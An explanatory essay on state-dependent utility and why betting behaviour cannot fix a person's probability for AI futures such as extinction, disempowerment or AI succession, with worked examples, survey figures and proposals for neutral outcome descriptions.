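# State-dependent utility and the measurement of beliefs about AI futures

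## Probability, utility and the attempt to read beliefs from choices

State-dependent utility is a concept in decision theory, the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, under uncertainty. A person's utility is state-dependent when the same thing, such as a hundred dollars, is worth more to them in some outcomes than in others. Economists use the concept mostly to study health and insurance. State-dependent utility also makes it harder to measure how probable someone thinks an event is. The traditional method is to see what the person will bet, but that depends partly on what the winnings would be worth to them. The problem is acute for forecasts about advanced AI, because many of the outcomes people ask about, from human extinction to extraordinary wealth, would change the value of money.

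Suppose a woman says there is a 20% chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2040, meaning a lasting loss of human control over the future, possibly with humans still alive. A colleague offers her a bet. If humans are still in control in 2040, she pays him $100, and if they are not, he pays her $500. She refuses, even though the offer is generous by her own estimate, since a fair prize at 20% would be $400.

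The colleague may conclude that she does not believe her own number. People who worry about AI are often told to bet money if they mean what they say. But she may dislike gambling, or doubt that he would pay. Or she may think that $500 would do her little good in a world that humans no longer control. In that case her refusal is consistent with her 20% estimate, and he has mistaken evidence about her values for evidence about her beliefs.

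### The terms, with numbers

A state is one of the mutually exclusive ways the world may turn out. Here there are two, "humans keep control" and "humans lose control". An act is an option, and we describe it by the prize it gives in each state. The bet is one act (lose $100 in one state, gain $500 in the other) and declining is another (nothing in either). A credence is a person's own probability for a state. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of its prize in each state by the credence for that state, and add up the results:

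expected utility of an act = sum over states s of p(s) × u_s(prize in s)

The small s on the u allows a prize to have a different utility in each state. Without it, utility is state-independent. In the standard theory, a person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

| | Humans keep control | Humans lose control | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
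| Bet, if a dollar is worth 1 in both states | −100 | +500 | +20 |
| Bet, if a dollar is worth half as much when humans lose control | −100 | +250 | −30 |

Her credence is 20% throughout. The last two rows differ only in how much an extra dollar matters to her in one state compared with the other. This ratio, the scale factor, falls from 1 to one half, so she now needs winnings of $800 to take the bet. If her colleague assumes that money is a constant prize (worth the same in every state), he will see that she requires at least $800 in winnings for a $100 stake and infer a probability of 100/900, or about 11%. This is an implied probability. It differs from the 20% she reports, although both her report and her bet are honest. If a dollar were worth twice as much to her in the bad state as in the other, she would accept winnings of $200, and he would infer 33%.

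This calculation does not include her horror of disempowerment. Suppose she thinks it so bad that we should subtract a million from every entry in the "lose control" column. Both acts then lose 200,000 in expected utility, the gap between them is still 30, and she still declines. A state's level is how good or bad it is in itself, whatever prize a person receives in it. Scale factors distort ordinary bets, but levels do not, provided the bet has no influence on which state comes about. Levels and scale factors are easy to confuse because the states people dread most are often also the ones in which they would have little use for money.

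### Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage

The idea of inferring credences from bets goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and the statistician Leonard Savage in the 1950s. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) writes that their work rests on a "methodological promise" that an observer can identify a person's beliefs about uncertain events well enough by watching their choices.

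Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and Probability*, asked what it could mean for one belief to be twice as strong as another. He proposed that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the intensity of a feeling, because the beliefs people hold most firmly are often ones they take for granted and have no feelings about. A belief can have a degree without ever leading to action, just as a lump of arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody does.

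His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that one road is the right one. Across the fields he sees someone he could ask. The surer he is of his road, the less far he will go out of his way to check it, so the longest detour he would make is a measure of his confidence. If r is the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of the longest detour d he would accept, his degree of belief is

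p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

If the right destination is worth 10 units more than the wrong one, and he would give up at most 2 units to make a detour, his credence is 80%. But the observer can infer this only if he knows the difference in value, r − w. A traveller who hardly cared where he ended up would also stay on the road, and an observer who overestimated his stake would mistake indifference for confidence. The observer makes a similar mistake about the woman who refuses the bet, by overestimating the value of a dollar to her.

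Ramsey thought betting was a "fundamentally sound" way to measure belief, but he listed several defects. An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and although small stakes reduce this problem, people do not like to bother about trifles. Some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change a person's opinion. Ramsey also saw that measurement becomes more complicated when a person cares whether the proposition is true. He therefore built his scale of values on propositions he called ethically neutral, meaning that two possible worlds which differ only in the truth of such a proposition are always equally good to the person. The result of a coin toss is usually ethically neutral, but human disempowerment by AI is not, because people care whether it happens.

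Once Ramsey had the scale, he could drop the requirement of neutrality. Suppose a person is indifferent between a world of value 20 for certain and a gamble that yields a world of value 100 if the proposition is true and one of value 0 if it is false. Ramsey then defines her degree of belief in the proposition as 20/100. As he noted in a footnote, this definition requires that for any value there is a world of that value in which the proposition is true and another in which it is false. For most propositions this is a harmless idealisation. For "humans go extinct" it requires extinction worlds that the person finds as good as the best worlds in which humans survive, and many people would deny that there are any.

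De Finetti made the connection between belief and betting still tighter. *Truth and Probability* offers the bet as a way of measuring something. For de Finetti it came close to being what probability means. *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* links this to his allegiance to operationalism, the doctrine of the physicist P. W. Bridgman that a concept gets its meaning from the operations by which we measure it. (Ramsey went a different way. Ramsey, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note he wrote in 1929, replaced his earlier psychological account with one on which probability is a condition of consistency for people who maximise expected utility.)

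Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, gave the programme its standard form. He saw two problems with asking people directly what they think. Many people doubt that "more probable to me" is a clear enough idea for a direct question, and even if it were, the answer might have nothing to do with how the person behaves when something depends on it. If the belief does affect behaviour, then behaviour can test for it. He imagined a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. The experimenters offer him a dollar if the egg he names turns out to be good. If he picks the brown one, it seems fair to say that he thinks the brown one more likely to be good.

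The experimenters also promise to exchange his eggs for two that are certainly good, whatever happens. Without this promise, he might have more use for a dollar if he were left with a bad egg than if he had two good ones, and his guess would reflect that difference as well as his opinion of the eggs. The exchange makes the dollar worth the same to him in either case. Nobody offering a bet on disempowerment can make a similar promise, because they couldn't make good the loss.

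Inferring beliefs from choices appeals partly to those who distrust what people say they believe. People may name a high probability of catastrophe to raise an alarm, or a low one to seem sensible, and they risk nothing either way. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, notes a more principled attraction, which is that the approach aims to ensure that the beliefs an observer identifies are the ones on which the person is ready to act. The approach need not involve real money. Savage also allowed a halfway method, asking people what they would do in a given situation, and he thought this the right method for someone who wants to check their own decisions for consistency.

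### When a prize changes its worth

Savage knew that the value of a thing can depend on the circumstances. Someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage replied that the real prizes are not the objects but outcomes such as a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless new racket while everyone else swims, and that the ranking of these outcomes does not change with the location. This is reasonable for picnics, but it creates a problem for bets about AI futures. It makes $500 in a world under human control and $500 in a world that humans have lost two different prizes, so a bettor can no longer win the same thing in both states.

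Health is an everyday example of state-dependent utility. An extra thousand dollars may matter more to someone with a serious illness because she needs care, or less if the illness rules out most of what she used to spend money on. Economists who study insurance routinely let utility depend on health, and Baccelli points out that this causes them no particular problem. One reason is surely that insurers have statistics on how often people fall ill and do not have to infer the probability from what their customers will pay, but no such statistics exist for disempowerment.

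The standard illustration of the problem is a husband whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Aumann sketched the case in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), and Baccelli develops it. The husband, Mr Smith, is a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife wants his expert opinion of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to elicit it by offering him bets. Suppose his credence that she will die is one half, and that her death would make him more cautious about money, so that x dollars are worth x to him if she lives and only √x if she dies. He can choose to receive a prize if she dies, or to receive the same prize if some other event occurs, which has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, he prefers to bet on the one-in-ten event (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.5 × 10 = 5). With a prize of $9, he prefers to bet on her death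 (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). The decision theorist therefore gets opposite rankings of the two events from large and small bets, although Mr Smith's credences stay the same.

Savage assumed that a person's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Mr Smith's bets violate this assumption, so the decision theorist can tell that something is wrong. If his wife's death only halved the value of every dollar, his bets would satisfy the assumption, but the probability inferred from them would still be wrong, because choices of this kind fit many different credences equally well.

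### Why AI outcomes are likely cases

Extinction is the extreme case, because a bettor who wins on extinction is dead, with no heirs, and no payout can matter to her. The scale factor for that state is therefore zero. Decision theorists call such a state null, meaning that differences between prizes in that state don't affect her choices, so she chooses as if extinction were impossible. Whether she thinks extinction is 1% or 90% likely, she will turn down every bet on it that pays afterwards. This is one reason real bets on AI catastrophe have had to pay one side in advance.

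The same problem can arise without death. Baccelli describes a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election and regards his victory as such an irreversible disaster for her country that she would not care about any payoff she received if he won. A foreigner who used her bets as a guide would conclude that the candidate had no chance. Some people may feel this way about disempowerment. Others may expect money to keep some of its uses, and a few might think that savings would matter more than ever if human labour had lost its value. Two people with the same credence could therefore easily have scale factors on opposite sides of one.

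People disagree more deeply about AI successor worlds, in which AI systems have replaced humans as the main agents. One person sees such a world as the end of everything worthwhile, while another sees the AI systems as something like descendants. They disagree about the level of utility in that state, which would not by itself change how they bet. The disagreement can affect their bets if the second person cares what her winnings could do for the successors and the first does not.

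The problem also arises with good outcomes. If AI made nearly everything cheap, an extra $500 might be worth very little, and someone confident of abundance would have little reason to bet on it. Suppose a person gives a credence of 0.5 to a fairly ordinary future, 0.2 to disempowerment and 0.3 to abundance, with scale factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Her bets depend on each credence multiplied by its scale factor, which gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.03. Rescaled to add up to one, these become implied probabilities of 79%, 16% and 5%. She thinks there is an even chance that AI will transform the world, but she bets as if the chance were about one in five. The scale factors are invented, and someone who expected abundance to go mainly to the owners of capital might put the last one well above 1. But whenever money is worth less at both extremes than in the ordinary future, bets will make the ordinary future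 look more probable than the bettor thinks it is.

### Who needs the belief

A person choosing only for herself loses nothing by leaving credence and scale factor unseparated, as long as nothing she does affects which state comes about. Her choice depends on the product of the two in each state, so a credence of 20% with a scale factor of one half leads to the same bets as a credence of one ninth, about 11%, with a scale factor of one.

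Other people need the probability separated from the utility. Mrs Smith, who has to decide whether to have the operation, wants her husband's knowledge of surgery without his attitude to money as a widower mixed in. Similarly, a minister who asks a computer scientist about disempowerment needs to know only how likely she thinks it is, because he has his own view, or his voters', of how bad it would be. A forecaster whose record others will check against events should give them a probability of the event, and so should each member of a group that wants to pool its opinions. If two members share a credence of 20% but differ in how much they would care about money afterwards, the probabilities implied by their choices will differ, and averaging those probabilities will partly average their tastes.

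Anyone who needs the credence in this sense does best to start with a description of the outcome that people who would welcome it and people who would dread it can apply in the same way. It then helps to know what choices can and cannot show about a belief, since that determines which methods of asking or betting are worth the effort. Before using the resulting number in a decision, one needs to interpret it in light of what the method assumes about the value of the prize and whether the person had a definite credence to begin with.

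## Describing an AI outcome without evaluating it

People's values can affect a stated probability in two ways. They affect what a prize is worth once the event has happened, which is why the woman who refused a generous bet looked less worried than she was. They can also affect which futures count as the event. If someone asks her for the probability of "catastrophe", "doom" or "the loss of humanity's potential", she has to decide which futures are bad enough to qualify before she can say how likely they are. Two people who agree about the likelihood of every possible future can honestly give different answers to such a question. Correcting for the value of money won't help, because the question doesn't involve money. The utility level of a future, meaning how good or bad someone thinks it is, doesn't distort ordinary bets, but it does determine whether she counts that future as doom.

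Some descriptions of AI outcomes leave almost no room for evaluation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. People who dread extinction and people who would welcome it can agree on whether any humans are left. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the strict biological sense of extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A collapse of civilisation does not count, because scattered populations might survive it, and a population too small to sustain itself does not count until its last member dies. Part of a description can still easily be lost in retelling. The summary at the top of the newspaper's article changes "within the next decade" to "this decade",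 which cuts the period from ten years to about four at most.

"Catastrophic" can also have a descriptive definition. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put a 10% chance on catastrophic harm from AI in the next five years without further safeguards, defined as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels, sets the threshold at the death of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Both thresholds are usable, but they are far apart. A $100 billion loss need not kill anyone, so the experts' 10% and Hubinger's 10% are estimates for very different outcomes.

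In the same week as Hubinger, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). "Irreversible" is a prediction, "catastrophic" is a value judgment, and "loss of control" is somewhere in between. Someone who welcomed an AI takeover could expect exactly the events Christiano has in mind and still deny that there is much risk of a catastrophe.

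### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he applies it to anything that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". AI systems built on Earth would presumably be Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world in which they had replaced humans would not have to count as extinction. Whether it met the definition at all would depend on whether the development that followed was desirable. Bostrom also includes what he calls flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. Recognising such a case requires some idea of what an unflawed future would be.

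In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia. In a note he extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents we might give rise to. Judging whether that potential has been destroyed requires knowing which futures are still achievable, a very difficult factual question, and how good they would be. Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century therefore combines a forecast with a value judgement, and a reader with other values can't simply adopt it.

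The earlier *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, defines an existential catastrophe differently, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. This definition better handles cases such as a global dictatorship that could in principle fall but almost certainly won't, where humanity would technically keep its potential but most of the expected value would be gone. However, the definition makes the event itself depend on probabilities, so the probability of such a catastrophe is the probability that humanity's prospects will get sharply worse. If those prospects were already close to hopeless, extinction would hardly qualify, because there would be little expected value left to lose. *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), by Hilary Greaves, examines such choices of definition, including whether to judge a catastrophe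 by how history turns out or by the prospects at the time, and what sort of probabilities to use.

These philosophers have a good reason to define the concept in terms of lost value. They want to know what humanity should prioritize, and this definition covers disasters that nobody has thought of yet but excludes anything that doesn't matter. But a forecaster who has to answer a question in these terms needs an ethical theory as well as a view about AI.

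"P(doom)", the informal term for a person's probability of disaster from AI, has the same problem in a looser form. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces experts' numbers as estimates of human extinction, but a footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition of P(doom), which covers "existentially catastrophic outcomes" in general. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, but lists individuals' numbers in one column, from 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for Yann LeCun.

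That column lists Christiano at 46%, which is his probability in *My Views on "Doom"* (2023) that humanity will somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he gives 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying within those ten years. His entry could have been 20%, 22% or 46% without any change in his beliefs.

### What AI researchers were asked

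The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading machine learning conferences four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these conferences.

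In 2023 the median for the same question was 5%. The median has therefore doubled, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

The 2023 round also shows what the wording can do. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those it reached, and assigned them at random to one of three versions. Each described the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

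| Cause in the question | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The deadline lowered the mean a little, as it should. Specifying the cause raised both the median and the mean, even though failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances might bring about the outcome and so can't be more probable than the outcome in the general question. The same two medians appeared in 2022, so chance is a less likely explanation. A definite mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. If so, neutral wording is not enough for a good question, because this effect doesn't depend on anyone's values.

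The shared description of the outcome is only partly neutral. Respondents have to judge whether a form of disempowerment is "similarly" severe to extinction, and they will draw that line in different places. The question also asks for one probability covering both outcomes, so the answers don't show how much of that probability belongs to extinction alone. Portfolio is careful about this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is less careful, citing the mean of 14.4% as the researchers' "extinction risk within 100 years" and leaving out disempowerment.

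AI Impacts also asked an explicitly evaluative question, about how good or bad the long-run effect of human-level AI would be for humanity. The five-point scale goes back to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose respondents gave about a one in three chance that the effect would be "bad" or "extremely bad". In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. This is possibly because some researchers expect kinds of disempowerment that they wouldn't call extremely bad. A reader commenting on the blog post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested something similar, that some people may think severe disempowerment is good, but then realised they had misread which questions the post was comparing. The question format could also explain the gap, since people who have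 to spread 100% over five options may well put less on the worst one than people who consider it alone.

Some researchers object to the whole line of questioning. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. He has a point, because a question about one terrible outcome invites people to take that outcome seriously, however it is worded. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a reworded version to the audience of an event at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5%. It lists the new wording, the audience's self-selection, the answer format and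 the passage of two years as likely reasons for the result.

### Whether AI successors would be a loss

One person may describe as extinction what another describes as progress. In *Human Extinction* (2023), the historian and philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Most people regard final extinction as a disaster, but they disagree about how to judge an outcome in which humans disappear and AI systems carry on.

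One view is that any replacement of humans would be a catastrophe, however admirable, happy or wise their successors were. Bernard Williams gave the classic defence of this kind of loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), without AI in mind. He imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who come to know us well and conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought the proper question for a human was "Which side are you on?", and that weighing up whether the aliens were right would miss the point.

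Yudkowsky objects for a different reason. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009) he argues that a future whose goals don't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. This allows, in principle, for non-human successors with the right values, but he expects the ones we would get by default to lack them. Evidence about what AI systems care about could therefore change his position, but not Williams's.

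Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that succession by AI is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Father of RL Thinks LLMs Are a Dead End* (2025), he said we can choose whether to see the successors as offspring whose achievements we celebrate or as strangers who ought to horrify us. The economist Robin Hanson, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), also treats AI systems as a kind of descendant. He points out that, given enough time, we should expect our biological descendants to do much of what people fear from AI, such as developing strange values and displacing their ancestors. Someone who replies that our grandchildren will at least be human is taking Williams's side rather than making a prediction about AI.

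In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Christiano asks which AI systems would be "good successors", meaning that it would be reasonable to hand the future over to them. He guessed that unaligned systems flourishing on their own terms would recover about a quarter of the expected value we would lose by building them, but added that more thought might change this estimate to zero or above 90%. He gives a high probability of disaster by most people's standards, but is very uncertain how much value would be lost in one.

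Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), point out that some artificial minds might get far more wellbeing than humans can from the same resources. They argue that in a very rich future, giving such minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% could come close to the best outcome by the standards of both. Humans would live comfortably but own only a tiny share of the total, so people will disagree about how high to rate this future on a scale of human disempowerment.

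### Credences first, values afterwards

An interviewer can avoid most of these disagreements by not asking about doom. Instead, she divides the future into cells, using descriptions that everyone can apply in the same way. She asks for a credence in each cell, checks that the credences add up to 100%, and only then asks how good or bad each cell would be.

For AI futures, three yes-or-no questions about a fixed date are enough to get started. Are any humans alive on 1 January 2100? If not, are AI systems still running and maintaining themselves? If there are humans, can they still change or shut down the AI systems on which their societies depend? Suppose that two people, after comparing notes, agree on these answers:

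| Cell | Credence |
|---|---|
| Extinction, no successors | 5% |
| No humans, replaced by AI successors | 15% |
| Humans alive but disempowered | 25% |
| Human control | 55% |

If doom means an Earth with neither humans nor successors, their P(doom) is 5%. If it means the end of the human species, it is 5% + 15% = 20%. If it also includes any lasting loss of human control, it is 5% + 15% + 25% = 45%. Someone who would welcome AI successors but dreads humans living on under their control would put it at 5% + 25% = 30%. These people agree on the probability of every outcome in the table, but a newspaper could report that one of them is nine times as worried about AI as another.

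The interviewer then asks both people to value each outcome on a scale where human control is worth 100 and extinction without successors is worth 0. Both put disempowerment at 40, but one gives AI successors 0 and the other gives them 90. If doom is any outcome worth less than 50, the first person's P(doom) is 45% and the second's is 30%. Neither had to estimate P(doom) directly, because it follows from their credences and values. A third person can calculate her own version by combining either person's credences with her own values.

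The table leaves out the cause of extinction because respondents would disagree about whether a virus counts as "from AI" if an AI system helped design it and terrorists released it. It is better to ask about causes afterwards. It also helps to keep each person's full set of answers, because group medians may not add up to 100%. When AI Impacts asked about five kinds of long-run effect, the means added up to 100% but the medians added up to only 75%. A table of those medians could be mistaken for a forecast even though it leaves a quarter of the probability unassigned.

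### Where neutral description runs out

"Control" is the least precise term in the table. Suppose that in 2100 governments have the legal power to switch off the AI systems that run their economies, but would face famine if they did, and always follow the systems' advice. One person will say that humans are in control because they could refuse, and another that humans lost control years ago. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence over their economy, culture and states bit by bit, as institutions come to need them less. Nobody could say exactly when control was lost. If a dictator commands obedient AI systems, a human is certainly in control, but the result might be no better for everyone else than rule by machines.

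An interviewer can replace an evaluative word with a test, such as whether elected governments could shut down the main AI systems within a year without mass deaths. Forecasters can estimate the probability of passing such a test, and observers in 2100 could check the result. But this is not quite the question people wanted to ask, and choosing the test requires a judgement about which kinds of power matter. Values have a milder effect here, since they influence which question the interviewer asks but need not influence how a respondent answers it. A respondent who thinks the test measures the wrong thing can still say how likely humans are to pass it.

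"Flourishing" is harder still. AI Impacts' example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, and it's hard to see how anyone could assess that without a view about what makes a life go well. Lifespans, incomes and self-reported satisfaction are all measurable, but a population might do well on all of them in a comfortable captivity that many of us would not call flourishing. It seems best to leave the word out of the cells and let people express their views on it when they give their values.

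Those values still depend on some of the beliefs that the procedure was meant to separate from them, because every cell contains better and worse worlds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a future of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. It would belong in the same cell as a world full of happy artificial minds. Suppose a respondent values the successor cell at 60. She may be sure that the successors would be conscious and think their lives worth somewhat less than ours. Or she may value a conscious successor world at 90 and an unconscious one at 0, and put the probability of consciousness at 2/3 (2/3 × 90 = 60). In the second case, new evidence that machines can't be conscious would lower her value from 60 to 0. In the first, it would contradict something she had been sure of, but nobody could have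 told from the 60 that her answer involved consciousness.

She can split the cell in two, one with conscious successors and one without, if she is willing to put a probability on something nobody may ever be able to check. But adding cells can bias the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each option they are offered. The table above has three cells in which humans lose control and one in which they keep it, so a respondent with no firm opinion would drift towards 75% for loss of control, compared with 50% if there were only one cell for each. A careful interviewer will first ask for the chance that humans keep control, then split up the remainder. She might also give a second group a version that divides the human-control cell into three, and check whether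 the total probability of human control changes.

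## Why choices alone do not fix a probability

Even with neutral descriptions of the outcomes, an observer cannot work out a person's credences from her choices alone. However many bets he watches her accept or refuse, a family of credences will fit them all equally well, each with its own assumption about what the prizes are worth to her. This is called non-identification. She may know exactly what she thinks, but she would have made the same choices if she had thought something else and valued money differently.

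### The derivation

Take the woman who puts disempowerment at 20%, and suppose for now that a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. Write f for an act and f(s) for the prize it pays in state s. The expected utility of f is then

0.8 × u(f(control)) + 0.2 × u(f(loss))

Since 0.8 = 0.5 × 1.6 and 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.4, the same sum is

0.5 × 1.6u(f(control)) + 0.5 × 0.4u(f(loss))

Every act has the same expected utility as before, so the two lines lead to the same choices. But the second line describes someone who thinks disempowerment is as likely as not, and who would get only a quarter as much from a dollar there (0.4/1.6). Nothing was special about 50%. If p(s) stands for her credences and q(s) for any other probabilities that are positive in the same states, then

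Σ p(s) u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] u(f(s))

The q(s) cancels, which completes the proof. The new state-dependent utility, [p(s)/q(s)] u, offsets the change in the probabilities.

Baccelli (2021) concludes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an observer could describe everyone who obeys the standard theory as having the same credences, for instance an equal probability for each state. Suppose a pessimist puts disempowerment at 80%, a sceptic puts it at 5%, and both value money equally in the two states. They will bet very differently. But two people who both put disempowerment at 50% would make these same bets if the first expected a dollar to be worth four times as much under disempowerment as otherwise (0.8/0.2) and the second expected it to be worth a nineteenth as much (0.05/0.95). People who bet differently about AI may therefore disagree only about how useful money will be.

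With ten states, bets can show how much of a prize in one state a person would give up for a prize in another, which yields nine independent ratios. But there are eighteen unknown numbers, nine for her credences (the tenth follows from the rest) and nine for her scale factors. Further bets measure the same nine ratios more precisely but add no new independent ones.

An observer can learn more about her tastes than her beliefs from her choices. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't change which prizes she prefers there, or how cautious she is about risking one for another. Baccelli points out that, outside null states, choices settle most of what decision theorists usually want to know about utility but leave the probabilities almost entirely undetermined. An observer can safely conclude little more than that she gives each non-null state some positive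 probability.

### Why the axioms let this through

Savage's theorem seems to show that choices can fix a probability. If a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is a utility function and a single probability function such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Two of the axioms also seem to rule out state-dependent utility. One, P3, requires that someone who prefers one prize to another also prefers it in every state that is not null. The other, P4, requires that the choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation violated P4.

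A change of scale is consistent with both P3 and P4. If dollars lose nine tenths of their value under disempowerment, $500 is still better than $100 there, as P3 requires. Large and small prizes shrink in the same proportion, so she bets on the same events whatever the size of the prizes, as P4 requires.

Stricter axioms of this kind would not help. An axiom is a condition on preferences, and the two descriptions of the woman come with identical preferences, so both satisfy the same axioms. Baccelli quotes Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, the statisticians and philosophers who have argued this point most forcefully, as saying that state-independent utility is "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

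In *A Definition of Subjective Probability* (1963), Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann let the prize in each state be a ticket in a lottery with known chances. If the woman is indifferent between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, then $40 has half the utility of $100 (counting nothing as zero), and the observer can establish this without knowing any of her credences about AI. But the lotteries only let the observer compare prizes within a state. If every dollar had a tenth of its usual utility under disempowerment, $40 would still have half the utility of $100 there. Anscombe and Aumann also assume that she ranks lotteries in the same way in every state, but that ranking would stay the same after such a change of scale.

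The probability in each theorem is therefore unique only if we assume that utility is state-independent. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this assumption a "convention" that the axioms do not imply. A defender of Savage might answer that it is a good convention, because the state-independent description is the simplest and predicts behaviour as well as any other. Baccelli agrees about prediction but denies that this helps anyone who wants to know what a person believes. The appeal to simplicity also wrongly assumes that there is only one simplest description.

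### Dollars and yen

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about exchange rates. A dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. A woman can have one of three tickets, each paying $1 in a different one of these three states and nothing in the others. She is indifferent between the tickets, and her utility is proportional to the amount of money. An observer who treats the dollar as the constant prize concludes that she gives each exchange rate a probability of one third.

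A second observer works in yen. To him the three tickets pay 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. If she is indifferent between a small prize in one state and a larger prize in another, he reasons, she must think the first state more likely. Her probabilities have to be proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, or 15 to 12 to 10, and dividing each number by their total of 37 gives the last column:

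| Exchange rate | Ticket pays | Same ticket in yen | Probability if dollars are constant | Probability if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 = 100 yen | $1 | 100 | .3333 | .4054 |
| $1 = 125 yen | $1 | 125 | .3333 | .3243 |
| $1 = 150 yen | $1 | 150 | .3333 | .2703 |

Both observers watched the same choices and used a state-independent utility, and her preferences satisfy the axioms in either currency. Each observer will say that the other has chosen a prize whose value changes from state to state, and no further bets in dollars or yen could settle who is right. If we side with the dollar because she lives in Ohio, or the yen because she lives in Osaka, we are relying on what we know about her life, not just her choices. Even in Ohio the exchange rate affects the price of imported cars, so perhaps neither currency has quite the same value to her in every state.

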